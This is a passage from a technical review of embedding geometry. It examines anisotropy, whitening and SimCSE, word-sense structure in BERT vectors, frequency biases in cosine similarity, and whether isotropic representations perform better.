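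Gao, Yao and Chen connect the second term to anisotropy more directly by showing that it is at least 1/τ times the average of all the inner products. That average equals the squared length of the mean vector, so a long mean vector keeps the loss high. They also argue that lowering the sum of all the inner products makes the variance more even across directions, because the sum is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products. But this bound is very loose. For 1,000 sentence vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, the sum is 500,500 and the largest eigenvalue is 500.5. Wang and Isola's theorem is a better reason to expect an even spread, and Gao, Yao and Chen did find more even variances in the trained models.

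"SimCSE: Simple Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings" plotted the alignment and uniformity of several methods. The positive pairs were STS-B sentence pairs that people had rated above 4 for similarity. Unmodified BERT had good alignment and poor uniformity. BERT-flow and whitening improved uniformity but made alignment worse, while SimCSE improved uniformity and kept alignment good.

Part of this contrast arises because alignment is defined as an absolute distance. Suppose that every vector has a shared part of length 3 and a residual of length 1 at right angles to it. After scaling to length 1, two paraphrases whose residuals have a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of 0.04, and two unrelated sentences have 0.2. Centring raises these values to 0.4 and 2. Alignment is now ten times worse, but paraphrases are as close as before relative to unrelated sentences. Worse alignment after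 whitening or BERT-flow therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they damaged the representation. SimCSE's result is more impressive because it spread unrelated sentences apart while keeping paraphrases close.

### Published scores

Researchers mostly compared these methods on seven datasets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings: the STS tasks of 2012 to 2016, STS-B and SICK-R. The score is the rank correlation between the pairs' cosine similarities and their ratings, times 100. Some datasets have several parts. The flow and whitening papers computed a correlation for each part and took a weighted average, while Gao, Yao and Chen merged the parts first and computed one correlation. They also give SimCSE's scores under the older procedure.

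All rows except the first are for the base version of BERT, and the scores are averages over the seven datasets. The unmodified, flow and whitening rows use sentence vectors that average the first and last layers. Li and colleagues wrote that they averaged the last two layers, but Su and colleagues found that Li's code averages the first and last.

| Method | Parts averaged | Parts merged |
|---|---|---|
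| GloVe, averaged word vectors | not reported | 61.3 |
| BERT, unmodified | 63.7 | 56.7 |
| BERT-flow, fitted to NLI sentences | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| BERT-flow, fitted to the test sentences | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| Whitening, fitted to NLI sentences | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Whitening, fitted to the test sentences | 69.2 | 64.3 |
| SimCSE, unlabelled sentences | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| SimCSE, labelled NLI pairs | 80.4 | 81.6 |

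SimCSE leads by a wide margin under both procedures. Its use of the special first token's vector doesn't explain the lead, because SimCSE scored only 1.3 points lower on STS-B's development set when it used the average of the first and last layers instead.

The size of the improvement from whitening and BERT-flow is much less certain. Whitening fitted to NLI sentences adds 3.9 points to BERT under one procedure and 9.6 under the other. On the 2012 task alone, whitening fitted to the test sentences scored 63.4 with the parts averaged and 42.9 with the parts merged.

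The two columns also differ on STS-B, which the procedure can't affect because STS-B is scored as a whole. Unmodified BERT scores 59.0 on it in one set of results and 53.9 in the other. For BERT-flow fitted to NLI sentences, the STS-B score was 58.6 in the original paper and 68.7 when Gao, Yao and Chen retrained it with the original code. *TSDAE* (2021), however, reports that a re-implementation of BERT-flow could reproduce the published results. These discrepancies are too large for the scores to show whether BERT-flow or whitening is better, but whitening is far simpler, which is a good reason to prefer it.

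Fitting a correction to the test sentences uses no ratings, but it requires all the sentences in advance. A search engine that receives new queries one at a time would have to fit the correction to older text, which is closer to the setup in the NLI rows.

### Contrastive training also changes the content

The table doesn't establish that more isotropy gives better sentence vectors, because SimCSE changes more than isotropy. Centring and whitening transform BERT's existing vectors, but SimCSE updates the model's weights, so its vectors can contain different information. The supervised version also learns from human judgements about which sentences follow from or contradict each other.

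Tests with a trained classifier show that SimCSE also changes the content of sentence vectors. Gao, Yao and Chen fitted a logistic regression to fixed sentence vectors on seven classification tasks. This classifier can undo centring or full whitening by adjusting its weights, apart from small effects of training, so differences between its scores mostly reflect which information is easy to extract from the vectors. SimCSE scored higher than published results for the same token's vector in unmodified BERT at recognizing paraphrases (74.4 against 71.1), but lower at classifying types of questions (89.8 against 91.4). Adding BERT's original masked-word task to SimCSE's training raised the average over the seven tasks from 85.8 to 86.6, while similarity scores dropped slightly. SimCSE's lead over whitening therefore reflects changes in both geometry and content, and similarity scores cannot separate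 their effects.

### How sentence embeddings are made now

The scores above are dated, since BERT-base is no longer the usual starting point, but contrastive training is still the core of the method. The Llama variants that Feng and colleagues studied were made with LLM2Vec, which turns a left-to-right model into an embedding model by enabling attention in both directions, then training on masked tokens, then training contrastively. The last step is SimCSE when the sentences are unlabelled. Echo embeddings are an alternative that leaves the attention unchanged and feeds the text to the model twice in a row, so that each token in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy.

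In tests on the meaning of single words, Feng and colleagues found that the first two steps of LLM2Vec alone often made Llama's vectors worse. Adding contrastive training usually fixed this. With contrastive training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better than both sizes of BERT at classifying verbs by whether they describe lasting or completed events. Contrastive training thus helps with tasks other than sentence similarity, which it was designed for.

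Researchers still use corrections after training, mostly as a preparatory step. Shravan subtracts the mean before computing cosines between the input embeddings of current models. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitens text vectors to help choose examples for training a language model, partly because the shorter vectors save storage and speed up the search. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) combines the two approaches by building whitening into the training.

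Whether whitening still improves results depends on the vectors and how they are used. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) sorts document vectors into a tree and searches it for answers to a query. Whitening improved this search with three embedding models on two datasets, probably because tree search works better when the dimensions are uncorrelated. It also improved ordinary inner-product search when the vectors were anisotropic, but in another case it mainly equalized the variances and had little effect on the geometry.

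Older results also suggest that whitening helps less once a model has been trained for similarity. It raised the average score of Sentence-BERT, a BERT model fine-tuned on labelled NLI pairs, by 1.8 points, compared with 3.9 for unmodified BERT under the same procedure. There is little evidence on whitening for current embedding models, so it is worth testing on the task at hand.

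## What similarity between vectors says about word meaning

Ethayarajh inferred from the low self-similarity of stopwords that the variation in a word's vectors depends more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of senses. This rules out one fixed vector per sense, but a word's vectors could still cluster by sense and vary within each cluster.

To see the difference, subtract the layer's mean and suppose that every vector then has length 1 and is the sum of a part for the word, a part for the sense and a part for the single occurrence. Let W, S and R be the squared lengths of these parts, which add up to 1. If all the parts are at right angles, including the parts for different senses, then

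two occurrences with the same sense: expected cosine = W + S

two occurrences with different senses: expected cosine = W

If a word has one sense, with W = 0.4 and R = 0.6, its self-similarity is 0.4. If a word has two equally common senses, with W = 0.5, S = 0.2 and R = 0.3, its cosines are 0.7 within a sense and 0.5 between senses, so its self-similarity is 0.6. The word with two senses has the higher self-similarity, even though its vectors depend on the sense.

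Senses can be easy to tell apart even when they account for little of the variation. With W = 0.3, S = 0.1 and R = 0.6, the difference between two equally common senses makes up only about 8% of the variation around the word's mean. The centres of the two senses are 0.45 apart. If the occurrence part spreads evenly over 768 dimensions, its standard deviation along the line between the centres is only 0.028. Each centre is then eight standard deviations from the midpoint, so assigning each vector to the nearer centre would almost never give the wrong sense. Real vectors spread less evenly, which makes errors more common. Still, low self-similarity doesn't imply that sense structure is absent.

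Stopwords arguably have more than one sense. "To" marks a direction in "to Paris" and an infinitive in "to leave". Testing whether a word's vectors reflect its senses requires words whose senses people have labelled.

### Finding a sense from the nearest vector

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, gave each new occurrence of a word the sense of the labelled occurrence whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They took the senses from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and considered only those that occurred with that word in the training data. They compared the larger version of BERT with ELMo and with Flair, whose context vectors come from models that read text one character at a time.

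The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last two test sets have no training data of their own, so Wiedemann and colleagues used two outside corpora instead. For these test sets, the table shows the scores from the corpus that worked better for BERT.

| Test set | Most frequent sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 | 66.9 |
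| SensEval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 71.4 |

BERT beats the most-frequent-sense rule by about 20 points on the two SensEval test sets, which is strong evidence that its vectors for the same sense of a word tend to lie close together. It scores well below specialized systems on the other two test sets. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute this mainly to sparse training data. The SensEval training sets have on average 11 and 33 examples for each sense of a word, while the corpora used for the other two tests have only 5 to 7. With so few examples, the nearest vector may come from a sentence that resembles the new one in ways unrelated to the word's sense.

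They also plotted the vectors of "bank" in two dimensions. Only BERT's vectors formed clearly separate clusters, so they concluded that ELMo and Flair do not seem to place senses in distinct regions. A strong version of this claim is wrong, since ELMo beats the most-frequent-sense rule by 12 to 13 points on SensEval. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences between senses that exist in a thousand dimensions.

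Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used the average vector of each sense instead of single occurrences, as Peters and colleagues had done for ELMo. The base version of BERT scored 71.1, against 64.8 for the most frequent sense, and accuracy rose steadily through the layers. (They list ELMo at 70.1, but Peters and colleagues reported 69.0.)

They then trained a linear map to bring vectors of the same sense closer together and move those of different senses apart. A map down to 128 dimensions scored 71.2, slightly more than the full 768-dimensional vectors, and they suggest that BERT encodes senses in a smaller subspace. But a random map to 128 dimensions still scored 69.6. Random maps roughly preserve the distances between points, so most of the result can be explained without a special sense subspace. Only the trained map's advantage over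 the random one supports the idea.

### Does the vector follow the sense or the surrounding words?

Different senses of a word usually occur with different words and topics, so vectors that only reflected the surrounding words would also cluster by sense. Coenen and colleagues tested how easily the surrounding words affect a vector. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as a man who "went" to London and a man who "went" prone on his stomach. They joined each pair with "and", which does not change the word's meaning in either sentence for a human reader.

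In the last layer, the share of words whose vectors were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead did not change how much closer the vectors were to the right sense than to the wrong one, so longer input alone did not cause the rise. The share would probably be higher than 2.43% on new text, because the average for each sense appears to include the sentence being tested.

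BERT's vectors are influenced by a nearby, unrelated use of the same word, but more than nine in ten were closest to the right sense. A vector's position depends on both the word's sense and the rest of the text, so either can produce a high cosine similarity between two occurrences.

### Self-similarity of words with one sense and several

If the vectors of words with more senses vary more, those words should have lower self-similarity on average. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021) tested this on 418 English words with one sense and 418 with several, using ten sentences per word from a corpus with hand-labelled senses. Each word with several senses had three sets of ten sentences: one where the word always had the same sense, one drawn at random, and one that covered as many senses as possible.

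In every layer of BERT, words with one sense had the highest average self-similarity. For words with more than one sense, self-similarity was highest in the same-sense sentences, lower in the random ones and lowest in the balanced ones. These three averages are for the same words, so word frequency can't explain their order. This is good evidence that mixing senses lowers self-similarity. The order was the same in ELMo.

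Garí Soler and Apidianaki also infer that BERT learned in training which words have several senses. They base this on the gap between one-sense words and the same-sense sentences, since all ten occurrences have the same meaning in both cases. But the one-sense words were much rarer, and rarer words tend to have higher self-similarity.

They did control for frequency in another experiment. They grouped words with several senses into those with two or three, four to six, and more than six, and sampled equal numbers of words from each of four frequency ranges. Self-similarity still fell as the number of senses rose, although the differences were smaller. The same was true when they balanced the groups by part of speech. However, this experiment used the random sentences, so it doesn't test the claim about same-sense sentences. The frequency ranges were also wide, with the highest running from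 49 million to 682 million occurrences, so words in the same range could still differ greatly in frequency.

For a single word, self-similarity is a weak guide to the number of senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki trained classifiers on BERT's cosines and compared them with a classifier that used only the word's frequency:

| Information used | One sense or several | Four groups by number of senses |
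|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Frequency alone | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Average self-similarity | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| All 45 pairwise cosines | 0.79 | 0.46 |

In the first test, which had 126 words, pairwise cosines classified only two or three more words correctly than frequency did. The advantage in the four-way test, about 20 words out of 252, is more convincing. The differences were also less clear in French, Spanish and Greek. In Greek, the groups were no longer in the right order after frequency was balanced.

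How well a word's vectors divide into clusters may be more informative than how much they vary. For 56 words with ten sentences each, Garí Soler and Apidianaki used the silhouette score. If a is a vector's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is near 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and negative when a vector is closer to another cluster than to its own. A word's average score had a correlation of 0.69 with how well human annotators agreed about the similarity of its uses. So words with clearly separate clusters in BERT tended to have uses that people also find easy to tell apart. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of 12 layers on a small set of words.

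### First and second sentences

One part of BERT's input vector marks whether a token belongs to the first or the second sentence. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, asked whether this difference persists in the last layer. If it did, a word's vector would depend on something unrelated to its meaning.

Residual connections can carry it there. If the input to a part of a layer is i + s, where s marks the sentence, the part's output after normalization is

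LayerNorm(Sublayer(i + s) + i + s)

This contains s, rescaled by the normalization. Repeating the step for all layers leaves a rescaled copy of s in the final vector. But the other terms also depend on s and could cancel the copy, so the algebra shows only that the difference can persist.

For each word piece, Mickus and colleagues compared its vectors from first sentences with their own average and with the average from second sentences, and vice versa. The vectors were always closer to their own group's average, with an effect that was larger than the one for grouping by word. Unfortunately, this has to happen with any two groups, because

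average |v − r|² = average |v − v̄|² + |v̄ − r|²

where v̄ is the group's own average and r any other reference point. If one splits ten occurrences at random into two groups of five, the expected squared distance to the other group's average is 50% larger than to the group's own. Mickus and colleagues also found that the effect nearly vanished for very frequent words, as it would if it came from small samples. A comparison with random groups would have settled how much is due to the sentence markers.

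In their last and more informative experiment, they summed the token vectors of each sentence, then correlated the cosine between two sentences' summed vectors with human ratings of how closely the sentences are related. When both sentences went into BERT together, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.37 on two datasets. When they went in separately, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.59. Word2vec, a static model, scored 0.37 and 0.53, so BERT did better than Word2vec only when the sentences went in separately.

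The sentence markers may not be the only cause. In a joint input, the two sentences also occupy different positions, and the tokens in each can attend to the other, which blends the two contexts as in the "went" experiment. Giving BERT one sentence at a time fixes the problem, whatever the cause.

The same paper reports that when each word piece is treated as a cluster, 25.9% of tokens have a negative silhouette score, meaning they are closer to the average vector of another piece than to that of their own. Mickus and colleagues see this as a sign of limited coherence, but about three quarters of the tokens were still closest to their own piece, and the test is strict. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 pieces, and the nearest other piece may well be a synonym or another form of the same word.

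### Frequent words have lower cosines

*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) noted that static vectors of words with similar frequencies are closer together than their meanings warrant. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT, the more often a word occurs in the training text, the lower the cosine similarity between two of its occurrences, even when people judge their meaning to be the same.

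Zhou and colleagues used the Word-in-Context dataset, which has about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. "Carry", for example, has different meanings in a sentence about carrying camping gear and one about sound carrying over water. They analysed same-meaning and different-meaning pairs separately, so that differences in meaning could not produce the effect of word frequency on cosine similarity. Frequency explained 13% of the variance in cosine similarity among same-meaning pairs and 14% among different-meaning pairs. The effect remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

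This causes errors when researchers apply one threshold to all words. Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine exceeded 0.8, the best threshold on the training data. Among the most frequent tenth of examples, people had labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold. Overall accuracy was 66%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set.

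The effect also occurs between different words. In a second dataset, with human ratings from 1 to 10, cosines were lower for frequent words even after accounting for the ratings.

Frequency and number of senses are hard to separate because common words tend to have more senses. Zhou and colleagues measured how widely each word's vectors scatter by finding the smallest sphere that encloses ten of them. For the words in Word-in-Context, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in the sphere's radius, number of senses alone explained 45%, and both together explained 58%. Frequency therefore adds 13 percentage points beyond number of senses, which adds 10 beyond frequency. The other 35 points, more than half of what the two explain together, could be attributed to either. The results of Zhou and of Garí Soler are compatible because each factor still has some effect when the other is controlled.

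It is unclear why the vectors of frequent words scatter more. Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric argument for the lower cosines, but it covers only two dimensions and, as they note, does not explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself. The reason may be that frequent words appear in more varied contexts, the factor Ethayarajh proposes. This would also explain the scatter of stopwords, which are the most frequent words.

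### Can one correct for frequency?

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, proposed to divide the cosine by a factor α for each of the two words:

α = 1 + m(b − log f)

Here f is the word's frequency, and m and b are constants fitted separately for stopwords and other words on the Word-in-Context training data. Frequent words get an α below 1, which raises their cosines.

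They argue that frequent words have longer average vectors, and that dividing by a larger length makes the cosine smaller. But a longer vector also has larger inner products, and the two effects cancel exactly, so length can't be the reason. The correction is better understood as a lower threshold for frequent words. With their constants and natural logarithms, it raises a cosine of 0.52 to 0.56 for an ordinary word that occurs a million times, which puts it above their threshold of 0.545. It hardly changes the cosine for a word that occurs a hundred times.

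On the development data, the method found 84% of same-meaning pairs, up from 75%, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 64% to 61%. These figures imply that overall accuracy did not improve and may have slipped from about 66% to 65%. The method reduces the bias against frequent words but does not make cosine similarity better at distinguishing meanings.

Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar result with a regression that predicts human ratings from cosine. Adding word frequency raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Knowing a word's frequency therefore helps to avoid a systematic error, but most of the disagreement between cosine and human judgement has other causes.

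### Ratings of words without context

Cosine similarity matches human ratings much better when researchers average a word's vectors over many sentences. Mickus and colleagues did this with BERT's last layer for 2,290 word pairs from MEN, a set of human similarity ratings. The correlation between cosine and the ratings was 0.705, compared with 0.669 for a word2vec model trained on a book corpus with the same tokens.

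Averaging helps because it removes most of what is specific to single occurrences. In the decomposition above, averaging 200 independent occurrences keeps W in full but reduces R to R/200. It also averages the word's senses together. A high score on MEN therefore shows that the word part of the vectors reflects meaning, but is not evidence about senses.

These scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. BERT's last layer and GloVe both scored far lower on MEN in Ethayarajh's comparison, probably because of his evaluation. The limited vocabulary of his sentences may have lowered the scores, so only comparisons within his table are meaningful. Outlier dimensions probably explain some of the decline he found in BERT's upper layers, since standardization helped those layers so much in Timkey and van Schijndel's test.

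### When training does not determine the cosine

A more basic objection is that cosine may depend on choices that don't affect the model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple type of recommender model. The data are a matrix X with one row per user and one column per item, such as a film. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors and those of XA the user vectors. It predicts an item's score for a user by taking the inner product of their vectors.

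Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties, with strength λ:

|X − XABᵀ|² + λ|ABᵀ|²

|X − XABᵀ|² + λ(|XA|² + |B|²)

The first formula depends on A and B only through their product, so multiplying any column of A by a nonzero number and dividing the same column of B by it changes the cosines but not the predictions or the penalty. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. A user with the vector (2, 1) then has scores of 3 and 1. If we multiply the items' first coordinate by 3 and divide the user's by 3, the scores stay the same, but the item vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Doing the same with the second coordinate instead would give a cosine of −0.8.

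All three versions are equally good solutions, so neither the data nor the training objective determines which cosine is right. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

The second penalty removes this freedom. It applies to the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, so only one way of dividing the scale between them minimizes the penalty. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that these unique cosines may not be the ones that best reflect meaning.

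A simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups illustrated the result. Three solutions of the first kind gave very different patterns of similarity between the same items.

### How far the result reaches

Steck and colleagues expect the same problem, or a worse one, in deep models because training often combines several kinds of regularization, but they did not test this. In a language model with separate input and output tables, coordinates can be rescaled without changing the predictions in exactly one place, the last hidden vector. The final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds an offset. Multiplying the scale and offset of one coordinate by 10, and dividing the matching column of the output table by 10, leaves every prediction unchanged, but that coordinate may now dominate the cosine. This could help explain how a coordinate can be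 huge in the last layer and hardly affect the predictions.

The argument is weaker elsewhere. If the model uses one table for input and output, rescaling a column also changes the input. In the middle layers, the residual connection carries each coordinate forward, where it affects the next normalization, so later weights cannot fully undo the rescaling. Training also starts from particular weights and often penalizes large ones, which favours some of the equivalent solutions over others. The cosine is then determined, but it depends partly on details of training unrelated to meaning.

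Standardization removes this particular problem, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplied it. Steck and colleagues also suggest training the model on cosine similarity directly. Contrastive methods such as SimCSE already do this, so the objection is weak when applied to their sentence vectors.

The result also shows only that cosines can be arbitrary, not that BERT's are. Arbitrary numbers would not correlate at 0.7 with human ratings, and using them to pick a word's sense would not be right three times out of four. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* interprets cosine as a sum of the meanings two words share along separate axes, such as topics. It first transforms the vectors with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently. The method normally gives these directions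 equal variance, so this interpretation also depends on first fixing the scale of each axis.

### Word meaning in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT. Feng and colleagues tested larger models, Llama with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, mainly by training small networks to predict properties of a word from its last-layer vector. In one task, the networks had to predict facts about five-word sentences, for example whether the subject was animate. The unmodified Llama models did badly when the vector came from a word before the subject, because a left-to-right model computes each word's vector without using later words. BERT did well whichever word the vector came from.

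If "bank" is the first word of two sentences, a left-to-right model gives it the same vector in both, even if its meaning differs. The match is not evidence of how the model handles the two senses, because the model can only distinguish them at later words.

Feng and colleagues used the word's own vector to predict human ratings of how concrete the word is in its sentence and how strongly it relates to 11 kinds of bodily experience, such as seeing and hearing. Unmodified Llama did about as well as BERT, and the larger versions of either model had no consistent advantage. Newer models' vectors therefore also contain information about meaning. But these results don't show that plain cosines between Llama's vectors reflect meaning equally well, because a trained network can ignore a long mean vector or an outlier dimension.

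### Which comparisons are sound

It is safest to compare occurrences of the same word in the same layer and test whether pairs with the same sense have higher cosines than pairs with different senses. All the pairs then share the word's frequency and the layer's baseline. Standardizing the coordinates on a large sample of text keeps outliers from dominating the result. Each sentence should be a separate input, with the word at a similar position and not at the very start. For left-to-right models, the words that make the sense clear have to come before the word being compared.

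Comparing self-similarity is reasonable only between groups of words with closely matched frequencies. Even then, it supports claims about group averages, not about how many senses a particular word has. Comparing stopwords with ordinary words fails this condition almost by definition, since no ordinary word is as frequent as "the".

A fixed cosine threshold is an unsound test of whether two uses have the same meaning, because it excludes too many pairs of frequent words and does not carry over between layers or models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder. A single check may catch an unsuitable model, but it can't correct for frequency, which varies from word to word within one model. Measuring how often the nearest labelled vector has the right sense is a better way to compare how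 well two layers or models distinguish senses, since it depends on the order of the cosines rather than their size.

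## Whether isotropic representations perform better

Many papers treat anisotropy as a defect to remove. This view combines three claims that need different evidence. Experiments give some support to the first, that comparing a model's vectors by cosine, without further training, works better when the vectors are isotropic. They give very little support to the second, that isotropy helps when someone trains a classifier on the vectors or fine-tunes the model for a task, or to the third and most ambitious, that isotropy is a sign of a better language model.

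### The case against anisotropy

Ethayarajh found the anisotropy of contextual vectors surprising because isotropy had both theoretical and practical benefits for static embeddings. Those who consider anisotropy harmful usually argue that a model whose vectors all lie in a narrow cone seems to leave most of its 768-dimensional space empty, and so has less room to tell words apart.

The practical evidence comes mostly from similarity tasks. Removing dominant directions, whitening and BERT-flow all brought cosine similarities closer to human ratings on average, and SimCSE brought them much closer still. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2022) reports that increasing isotropy also significantly improves multilingual BERT. That model is highly anisotropic but has no outlier dimensions, so the gain can't come only from suppressing a few extreme coordinates. *Redundancy,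 Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* cites similar gains in document search.

The capacity argument is weak when the cone results from a long mean vector, because the mean takes up only one direction. The vectors of OPT-6.7B, for example, vary in thousands of directions even though their average cosine similarity is very high. The argument fits the nearly flat cloud of Qwen3-8B better, but even there the small remaining variance contains usable information.

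A narrow cone doesn't by itself lower a model's score on a similarity benchmark. Subtracting a component that all vectors share keeps the pairs in the same order of cosine similarity if the residuals are equally long and perpendicular to that component. The cosines then spread over a wider range, but their rank correlation with human ratings doesn't change.

Corrections can therefore improve these scores only by changing the order of the pairs. The order can change because real vectors differ in length and in how far they extend along the mean, and because whitening reduces the weight of high-variance directions. The new order should be better if those directions mostly encode word frequency, as Mu and Viswanath found for static vectors.

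### Anisotropy and BERT's poor sentence vectors

*PromptBERT* (2022) tested whether anisotropy explains why unmodified BERT does badly at sentence similarity. It made sentence vectors from the same model in two ways, by averaging the static input embeddings and by averaging the last-layer vectors. For each, it computed the correlation with human ratings and the average cosine between sentences.

In RoBERTa and in the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, the last-layer vectors did significantly worse than the input embeddings. This drop in performance did not seem related to the average cosine, and *PromptBERT* concludes that anisotropy is not a key factor in the poor results. It points instead to biases in the token embeddings, such as their dependence on word frequency. Li and colleagues, who designed BERT-flow, also regard word frequency as a source of distortion, but they attribute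 the poor similarity scores to anisotropy.

A comparison of a few models can't rule out a smaller effect of anisotropy. But the result is compatible with the success of whitening. Average cosine mostly reflects the mean vector, while whitening also changes the weight of every direction, so whitening can improve the vectors even if a high average cosine was not what made them poor.

More isotropy can also be harmful without any training. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) studied text clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled texts into groups. According to Mickus and Attieh, they found that encouraging high anisotropy gave high-quality vectors for clustering.

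For example, suppose ten-dimensional text vectors fall into two equally large topics, with centres at 3 and −3 on one coordinate and independent noise of variance 1 on all ten. The average squared distance is 20 between texts on the same topic and 56 between texts on different topics. Whitening divides the topic coordinate by √10 and leaves the others unchanged, so the averages become 18.2 and 21.8. The vectors are now isotropic in the sense that they have equal variance in every direction, but distance hardly separates the topics any more.

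When embeddings are compared by cosine or distance without further training, isotropy therefore helps if the strongest directions obscure the differences of interest, and hurts if they carry those differences. In BERT's sentence similarity scores, the strongest directions mostly obscured the relevant differences.

### Search models and changes of wording

Dense retrievers are search models that turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors best match the query's. They also compare vectors by cosine or inner product, but developers train them for that comparison, usually with a contrastive objective. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) examined whether isotropy predicts how well these models handle queries altered by misspelling words, changing their order, substituting synonyms, paraphrasing or rewriting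 in more natural language.

Average cosine was the clearest signal, across models, of vulnerability to misspellings and other surface changes. IsoScore, another measure of isotropy, showed only suggestive trends that depended on the context. This is evidence that average cosine can be informative even though it doesn't measure the shape of the embedding cloud.

Adding a training term that encourages more evenly spread angles did not consistently improve robustness, and neither did letting the models attend to words on both sides. Average cosine therefore looks more useful for diagnosing a retriever than as a training target. Models with low average cosines may also differ in size or training data, and within the Qwen3 family larger models tended to be more robust.

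The geometry may explain why the intervention failed. If all document vectors have the same norm and the same component along a shared direction, that component adds the same amount to every document's score for a given query. Removing it lowers the average cosine but doesn't change the ranking. However, two interventions in one setting don't rule out that some other change to the geometry would help.

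### Tight classes and equal variance

A trained classifier can learn which directions matter, so it doesn't need the embeddings corrected for anisotropy, and it could even do better when variance is uneven across directions. A linear classifier scores each class by the inner product of the input vector with that class's weight vector. When training also changes the input vectors, as in fine-tuning, it tends to move each one towards its own class's weight vector and away from the others. Mickus and Attieh argue that this objective is best met when the vectors in each class collapse to a single point, which conflicts with isotropy.

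Four points in the plane show the conflict. Put (2, y) and (2, −y) in one class and (−2, y) and (−2, −y) in the other. As y shrinks, each class gets tighter. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly compact clusters, rises, and IsoScore falls:

| y | Silhouette score | IsoScore | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.12 | −0.33 |
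| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |

The example works only if isotropy is defined as equal variance in every direction. Average cosine is the same in all four arrangements, so that measure shows no conflict.

With more classes, the limit is higher but still low. If each of c classes has collapsed to a point, the vectors vary in at most c − 1 directions, so IsoScore is at most (c − 2)/(d − 1) in d dimensions. For ten classes in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.01.

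This count of directions is a better argument than Mickus and Attieh's own derivation. They reduce the goal of a high IsoScore to maximizing the sum of the squared distances between all points, which would require pushing members of the same class apart. As they acknowledge, this reduction drops the denominator of a cosine. Without it, the sum measures only the total spread. For example, doubling every vector would quadruple the sum without changing IsoScore.

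They also tested the conflict by training the embeddings themselves. One test used sentence vectors of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and another used pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. Two more used word2vec vectors, labelled by part of speech and by broad category of meaning. Over 1,000 training steps with a linear classifier, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell in all four tests, with correlations between the two measures ranging from −0.81 to −0.98. Further tests with three sentence-embedding models on eight tasks showed the same trend.

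The consistent direction of these correlations matters more than their strength, since any quantity that rises steadily during training will have a strong negative correlation with one that falls steadily. Mickus and Attieh measured only the vectors they were training, so their experiment shows how a classification objective changes vectors, not which vectors are best for classifying new text. They note that enforcing isotropy could even help with new text by keeping the vectors from fitting one set of classes too closely.

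Isotropy rules out compact classes, but a classifier can be accurate without them. In the first row of the table, where IsoScore is 1, a vertical line separates the two classes perfectly. The same can happen in 768 dimensions. If the first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the other 767 contain independent noise of variance 1, the cloud is perfectly isotropic. The silhouette score is only about 0.001, but a classifier can get every example right using only the first coordinate.

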